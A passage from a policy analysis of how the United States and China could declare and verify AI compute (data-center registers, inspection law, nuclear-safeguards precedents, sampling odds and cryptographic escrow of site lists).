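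### Who can see what

The table compares what each audience can learn about the items in a compute declaration. "Outsiders" means the public and foreign governments that rely on open sources, so their entries leave out anything learned through spying.

| Item | US: outsiders | US: own government | China: outsiders | China: own government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Most very large ones | The same, plus grid records | Many very large ones | Registered sites above 100 racks |
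| Owners | Usually | Usually | Often | Registered operators |
| Chips | Estimates | Estimates; some export records | Rougher estimates | Number and domestic share, from the 2025 census |
| Links between chips | Occasional announcements | No regular reports | Few announcements | No regular reports |
| Power | Permits and utility cases | The same; survey planned | Satellite estimates | Monthly use at inspected sites |
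| Large training runs | News and company announcements | No general reporting duty | Some technical papers | Job logs from some subsidized users |
| End users | Some large contracts | Some checks on Chinese customers | Few | Customer names in some cities |

The column for China's government has the most fields filled in, though the fields come from different agencies and some cover only one city. The government withholds most of this information from outsiders, and its census rules forbid companies from disclosing their answers.

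American law protects company data too. The EIA could use the answers to its proposed survey only for statistics. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department couldn't disclose a company's confidential information unless the president decided that withholding it would harm national defense. The president would have to make that finding to give Beijing a list of American clusters, so it would be simpler for Congress to pass a law for the agreement. Both governments would need new legal authority, or a new round of reporting, before they could exchange much of this information.

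### Could Chinese inspectors enter an American data center?

Chinese inspectors could probably enter most American commercial data centers, but a company could delay them and the president might be able to keep them out. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that even federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to admit them.

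Congress applied that principle to foreign inspectors in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If it copied the act for data centers, an inspection would work as follows:

1. American officials notify the company and ask for its consent.
2. If the company refuses a routine visit, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show that the site is subject to inspection, but not that the company did anything wrong.
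3. If the company refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.
4. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.
5. Inspectors can't send samples to a laboratory outside the United States.

The third step would make completeness harder to check than correctness. Routine visits go to declared sites, for which an administrative warrant is fairly easy to get. A challenge inspection would often target an undeclared building, and the evidence might be a Chinese satellite image of unusual cooling equipment. An American judge might not consider that probable cause.

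The president's veto is the bigger problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't give its members a general right to refuse inspections on national security grounds, but Congress gave the president one in American law. China could do the same in a law implementing a compute agreement. Each government could then keep inspectors out of the buildings that most worried the other.

The rule on samples would hinder inspections less. A data center's equivalent of a chemical sample is a log file or a saved copy of a model, and inspectors could examine those in the United States. The verification design with network taps already keeps the data at the site.

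The United States made a similar exception for nuclear inspections. Its Additional Protocol with the IAEA lets the American government exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with the places and information connected to them. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. At other sites it can use "managed access", which means covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go. A compute agreement on these terms would cover Amazon's commercial clusters but not the intelligence agencies' clusters.

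Inspections could also expose trade secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them. The 1998 act also allows companies to seek damages from the United States if international inspectors leak their confidential information. Chemical recipes can be valuable, but the theft of a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so American companies would presumably demand strict limits on what inspectors could see.

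Legal preparation also takes time. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and inspections of American industry began in 2000. The US Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards entered into force more than ten years after it was signed. The draft AI treaty gives states 120 days to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal barriers out of their analysis but warn that these may be reached before technical limits, and the American record supports that warning.

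Beijing has fewer domestic obstacles to foreign inspections. Its energy inspectors already enter data centers and copy documents, and private companies would find it hard to resist an order to admit foreign inspectors. The same authority would also make it easier for Beijing to warn a company before the foreign inspectors arrived.

### Why both sides could think they were losing

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to know whether the rival is complying, but whatever it shows in return may help the rival in a war. For each side, the exchange comes down to:

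net gain = value of what it learns − cost of what it reveals

In an invented example, each country has 100 large data centers. Public sources already allow China to list 80 of the American ones and the United States to list 40 of the Chinese ones. The United States declares all 100 of its data centers, while China declares 90, including the 40 the United States already knew about, and hides the other ten.

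| | China learns about the US | The US learns about China |
|---|---|---|
| Sites already known | 80 | 40 |
| New sites in the declaration | 20 | 50 |
| Sites still hidden | 0 | 10 |

The United States gets the better deal by number of sites, and Beijing would see that it had revealed 50 sites and learned about only 20. But Washington might be dissatisfied too. If it had joined mainly to find secret training projects, the ten missing sites could matter more to it than the 50 new ones, and it wouldn't know how many were missing.

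China could also doubt American declarations. Washington has no full register of sites, so an honest declaration might leave out several, and Beijing could mistake the omission for cheating. The American right to exclude military sites would add to that suspicion.

Asking for more information may not help. Daley describes a loop in which a state fears spying and restricts what inspectors see. The restrictions leave the other side less certain, so it asks for more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better data analysis can make this worse, because even a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centers are. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from the stored reports years later.

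The balance depends on which information the two sides exchange:

| Information | What would be new to China | What would be new to the United States | Who probably reveals more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Mostly smaller sites | Many large and small sites | China |
| Chips at each site | Exact numbers in place of estimates | Exact numbers, and how far China relies on Nvidia | China |
| Large training runs | Plans of the leading American developers | Plans of the leading Chinese developers | United States |

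The United States probably reveals more in the last row because it has far more compute and so can do more very large runs. A package that combined all three could be more balanced than an exchange of site lists alone, because China would give up secrecy about its buildings and the United States about its companies' plans. Washington may still refuse if it expects to keep its lead.

### Doesn't China already have what it needs?

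For the most part, Beijing has little reason to bargain for the location and approximate size of the largest American sites, because this information is already public. An official American declaration would give a more exact figure for Colossus 2 in Tennessee than Epoch AI's estimate, but it would hardly surprise anyone in Beijing.

But public data show very little about how companies use their chips. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, which is 34 times a threshold of 10²⁶. The cooling towers would look much the same whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

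Electricity figures don't solve this. An analyst could estimate the power needed to answer users and assume the rest went to training, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of twelve, because published figures for the energy used by one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026). ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to make data centers report electricity for training and for running models separately. If Congress did so and published the figures for each site, China would get some of this information without an agreement, which would strengthen the objection.

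Journalists and former employees reveal some American training plans, probably more often than their Chinese counterparts do. But their reports are incomplete and often appear after the training has begun, so Beijing can't rely on them to rule out other large training runs.

The United States could also become less open. Companies disclose much of this information under rules on investment, pollution and electricity prices, which were not written to reassure China. If officials came to see data center locations as a military secret, they could restrict permit records and satellite images. A binding declaration would protect China against that loss, but this protection has little value to Beijing while the records stay open.

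The objection therefore weakens the case for trading site lists much more than the case for trading information about how compute is used. If American negotiators offered only a list of sites, they would be asking China for a large concession in return for a small one. To make the exchange worthwhile for Beijing, they would probably have to offer advance notice of large American training runs and some way to verify it. That would require a reporting duty that Washington doesn't currently impose on American companies.

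## How could a national register become an international declaration?

Nuclear inspectors start from a country's own accounts of its uranium and then check them. An AI agreement could use China's register of data centers in the same way.

### Accounts first, inspectors second

The nuclear rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. An IAEA article explains the basic idea, which is that a national organization lays the foundations for the international checks. In outline:

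1. The government divides its nuclear facilities into accounting areas and keeps records of what enters and leaves each one.
2. It sends the IAEA a first report on all the material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
3. Inspectors check that report. At this stage they can go anywhere that the report, or their own visits, show material to be.
4. The government then reports changes every month and compares its books with regular physical counts.
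5. Inspectors take their own measurements and, where the agreement allows, attach seals and install equipment. They can make some routine visits at random and without notice.

The result for each accounting area is a figure for "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = amount in the books − amount found

Small differences between records and inventory are normal with nuclear material, because measurements are never exact. Chips are easier to check, since inspectors can count them one by one. Suppose a data center starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. Its books should show 11,500. If inspectors find 11,380, then 120 chips are missing, more than seven times the draft treaty's limit for an unregistered group. The cause could be theft, a secret project or a clerk who forgot to record an outgoing shipment.

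The IAEA has to make full use of the national accounts but reach its own findings. How often it inspects a plant depends partly on whether the plant's operators are independent of the people who keep those accounts. Some Chinese data centers might lack this independence. MIIT, for example, both keeps the register and regulates state-owned China Mobile. Under the nuclear model, inspectors would have a reason to visit China Mobile's sites more often.

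### Two rivals that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil added another layer of oversight in 1991, when they founded a joint agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) explains that both countries kept their national authorities. ABACC checks the two countries' accounts, and the IAEA then draws its own conclusions. The two agencies share equipment and procedures to avoid duplicating work.

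*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how Argentine and Brazilian engineers inspect nuclear plants in each other's countries. The inspectors usually work at nuclear facilities in their own countries, so they know the technology well. ABACC, the agency that runs the inspections, costs the two governments only about $5 million a year. It reports that it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

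American and Chinese data center engineers could inspect each other's sites in the same way. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so if the two teams disagreed about a count, no third party could settle it.

Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that their agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The United States and China are a long way from all three. In South America the technical work began early, with a working group that met every month from the mid-1980s to design common accounts. American and Chinese engineers could also start with the technical work.

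### Who would answer for China?

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW says this can be an existing ministry or a new body. India's National Authority collects companies' data and checks it for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to a legal text on Indian Kanoon. The authority also expects the officials who escort inspectors to protect the site's confidential information.

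China's office for implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is in MIIT. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes an online system for collecting declaration data and a joint meeting of 17 government bodies that deals with larger questions. China's declaration for 2022 covered 1,450 chemical plant sites, more than the 1,129 computing facilities on the National Data Administration's test platform at the end of 2025.

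MIIT also has rules for turning company reports into a national declaration, summarized in ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025). The rules set deadlines for companies, specify how officials should review the data, and provide for corrections after China has submitted its declaration.

All this makes MIIT the obvious candidate for a national authority on compute. Its main drawback is that it also promotes the industry and has a target for expanding it, so it may not want to find violations. The National Data Administration would have to contribute its platform data, and the military would have to cooperate. Military cooperation has a small precedent, since OPCW officials visited a facility at the Chinese military's Institute of Chemical Defence in 2019, but opening one declared laboratory is much easier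 than opening a military AI cluster.

### Six steps

China and the United States could build up a declaration gradually. The table shows what the Chinese side has and lacks for each step.

| Step | What China already has | What is missing | Who could lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on definitions | Categories of compute; totals at FP16 | A list of covered chips; a common definition of a site | MIIT, with CAICT |
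| Exchange national totals | Totals published every few months | Chips abroad and in military use; numbers by chip model | National Data Administration |
| Exchange site lists | Register of sites above 100 racks | Most smaller sites; owners of chips in rented racks | MIIT |
| Make baseline visits | Energy inspectors who already enter large sites | Serial numbers; a right of entry for foreign inspectors | MIIT and provincial inspectors |
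| Check sites at random | A register to draw from | A fair draw; short notice | MIIT, as host |
| Install independent monitors | Operators' own meters and logs | Equipment that both sides trust | A joint body |

The definitions need a common unit. Nuclear agreements use the "effective kilogram", which gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons grade. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the formula is:

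effective kilograms = weight × enrichment²

In nuclear safeguards, 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent count as four effective kilograms. H100-equivalents could serve as a similar common unit for chips, provided both sides calculated them at the same numerical precision. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement also has to specify which types of chip it tracks. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could be used to violate the agreement.

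National totals would give the United States little information that China doesn't already publish, but they could be used to check the later site list, which would have to add up to the same number. If China declared 2.2 million H100-equivalents and its sites added up to 1.7 million, it would have to explain the other 500,000.

Inspectors would establish the starting count in baseline visits. They could record serial numbers and install cameras, so that on later visits they only had to look for changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that physical inspection takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

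The inspection workload seems manageable. ABACC's 114 inspections in 2020 took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and follow-up, or about eight days each. At that rate, visiting 400 data centers would take about 3,100 inspector-days, a year's work for 14 people. A site with 100,000 chips would probably take longer to inspect than most nuclear facilities, but inspectors could check a sample of the chips.

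Permanent monitors make the most sense at the largest sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a device on the line between a data center and the outside world, rather than on every server. The three Chinese sites that Epoch AI measured, at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei, together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents. Monitors at those three would cover roughly a tenth of China's official total.

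*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that data center inspections work much better if an agreement also requires chips that log their own activity. Most Chinese data centers wouldn't have such chips until they got new hardware, so early inspections would depend on counting chips.

### How much would 60 visits prove?

Inspectors can't visit every site every year, so they need to know how much a random sample tells them. If a list has N sites, d of them have false entries and inspectors visit n, then:

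chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that happen to contain only true entries. With 400 declared sites, 10 false entries and 60 visits, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 81 percent. It depends heavily on how many entries are false:

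| False entries among 400 sites | Chance that 60 visits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

If 10 entries were false, inspectors would need 103 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The length of the list matters less. If the list had 1,129 sites and 28 were false, almost the same proportion, 60 visits would still give inspectors a 79 percent chance.

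Random visits are a poor way to catch a single large misstatement. A false figure for one site with 100,000 chips would matter more than false figures for ten sites with 500 chips each, but the formula gives every site equal weight. Inspectors should therefore visit the largest sites every year and sample the rest.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize a false entry when they visit. If they noticed only half of the false entries, the 81 percent would fall to about 54 percent. Advance notice would make detection even less likely. A data center that declared 10,000 chips but had 15,000 would have to remove 625 eight-chip servers to hide the difference. At 90 servers a day, its staff could probably do that with a week's notice, but hardly in 24 hours. The IAEA rules allow a week for many nuclear facilities and 24 hours for the most sensitive ones. A compute agreement would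 need the shorter period, at least for sites without cameras.

Neither China nor the United States should control which computing sites are inspected. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests a method for missile silos that would also work for computing sites. The state first commits to its list in encrypted form, and a public random number generator then chooses which silos it has to show. This would prevent China from steering inspectors to honest sites and the United States from picking the sites it most wanted to spy on.

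These percentages apply only to declared data centers. N excludes undeclared sites, so they would never be sampled. If China declared 400 sites truthfully and hid 20 more, inspectors could visit all 400 and find nothing wrong. To find the other 20, they would need satellite images, electricity data or chip sales records.

### The more inspectors see, the more they learn

Each of the six steps would give the United States more confidence and more secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to stop it. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, their condition for a deal without inspections is:

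[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is what the first state risks by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain:

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet.
- S is the value that the deal creates for the two states together.
- G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully.
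- k is the cost of trying.

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 0.5 for k, the deal holds only if τ is at least 50 percent. If spies and satellites would detect only 30 percent of attempts, the two states need inspections to make up the difference. But inspections also reveal to the other side where to strike and what the inspected state lacks. If the inspections needed to reach 50 percent would reveal too much, no deal is possible.

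Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what it learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful arms limits applied to battleships and other capital ships, which they could monitor through espionage alone. The largest AI data centers, unlike small ones, are a little like battleships, since other countries can find many of them without permission.

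Rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on a closely monitored agreement.

Daley wants to reduce the conflict through "filterability", which would let monitors learn whether a state is complying but nothing else, and let the state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He points to early work that measures and reduces leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole agreement could work this way against a hostile state.

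Managed access meets this standard only in part. Inspectors could read serial numbers without logging in to any server, and Chinese escorts could check the inspectors' notes and equipment, but not what they remember about the building's layout or weak points. Under IAEA rules, a state can request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can track the material going in and out. The equivalent for AI would be a closed hall whose power and network lines inspectors could measure from outside.

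If China reported only the total operations performed by all its declared data centers each quarter, the United States would learn little about any one company. But it also couldn't tell whether the total was true without seeing some of the figures behind it. Totals are therefore useful mainly when inspectors can check a few of the underlying records at random.

Sealed commitments would let China make a full declaration at once and reveal it gradually. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a system for North Korea, which might fear that a list of its nuclear sites would become a list of targets. For China it would work as follows:

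1. China divides its map into squares about a mile wide. A rectangle around the whole country would contain roughly 8 million.
2. It seals an entry for each square, including the empty ones, so that nobody can tell how many sites there are.
3. It combines the hashes of all the entries into a single short code and gives that code to the United States.
4. Before an inspection, China opens the entry for that square. About two dozen hashes are enough to prove that the entry was in the original declaration.

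The method also helps check whether the declaration is complete. If American analysts found a suspicious building, they could give China the coordinates and ask it to open the square that contains them. If the declaration included the building, inspectors could visit later to check the details. If it didn't, China would have to explain why and admit inspectors. Opening the square would reveal nothing about the others.

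If China tried to protect itself by listing thousands of buildings that contained no chips, random visits would soon expose some of the false entries.

Of the three methods, sealed commitments come closest to meeting Daley's demand, at least for checking whether a particular building is on the list. They don't guarantee that the list is accurate, because a state can seal a false declaration. They also only delay disclosure, since inspectors learn where a site is when they visit it.

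Military clusters would remain the hardest case. IAEA rules let a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use. The state must report the total quantity and composition of the material, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details of the activity. Under a similar rule, China could report 50,000 H100-equivalents in military use without saying where they were. That would make the national total more complete. But at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and inspectors would have no way to check whether they had.

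### Could one office fake all the records?

A central register might make it easier for Beijing to deceive other governments. If each province kept its own records, officials would have to change many of them to hide a large project. With a single national register, they could delete a cluster once, and every report based on the register would omit it. Inspectors would lose the chance to catch contradictions between sources, which nuclear inspectors also look for.

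The usual reply is that the register is only one of many records. A commercial cluster also leaves electricity bills, energy inspection reports, customer contracts, company accounts and perhaps voucher claims. Suppose Beijing wanted to hide 20 clusters with eight records each, and its officials overlooked 3 percent of the 160 records. The chance that at least one record would give the deception away is:

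1 − 0.97¹⁶⁰ ≈ 99 percent

This is too optimistic because it holds only if inspectors see all 160 records and the mistakes are independent. If one office used software to rewrite every record from the same false list, there might be no contradictions.

Records outside China are harder for Beijing to change. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. It considers methods that could be ready in about a year, with checks by the American export control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors. It suggests that the same methods could help monitor an international AI agreement. If Nvidia's records showed 50,000 chips sold to a Chinese company that had declared 30,000, inspectors could ask about the other 20,000. Such records will become less useful as China replaces foreign chips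 with its own.

Older records could also help. Before negotiations began, China could seal its energy inspection files and its 2025 census returns, which companies filed when no compute agreement existed. Officials who later wanted to hide a cluster recorded in those files would have to refuse to open them, which would itself be a warning sign.

Old records and matching records would not reveal a cluster that had never appeared in civilian files. If the military built a data center with Chinese chips and its own power supply, no bill or census return would contradict a declaration that left it out. Beijing could hide such a site whether it kept its civilian records in one register or across many offices.
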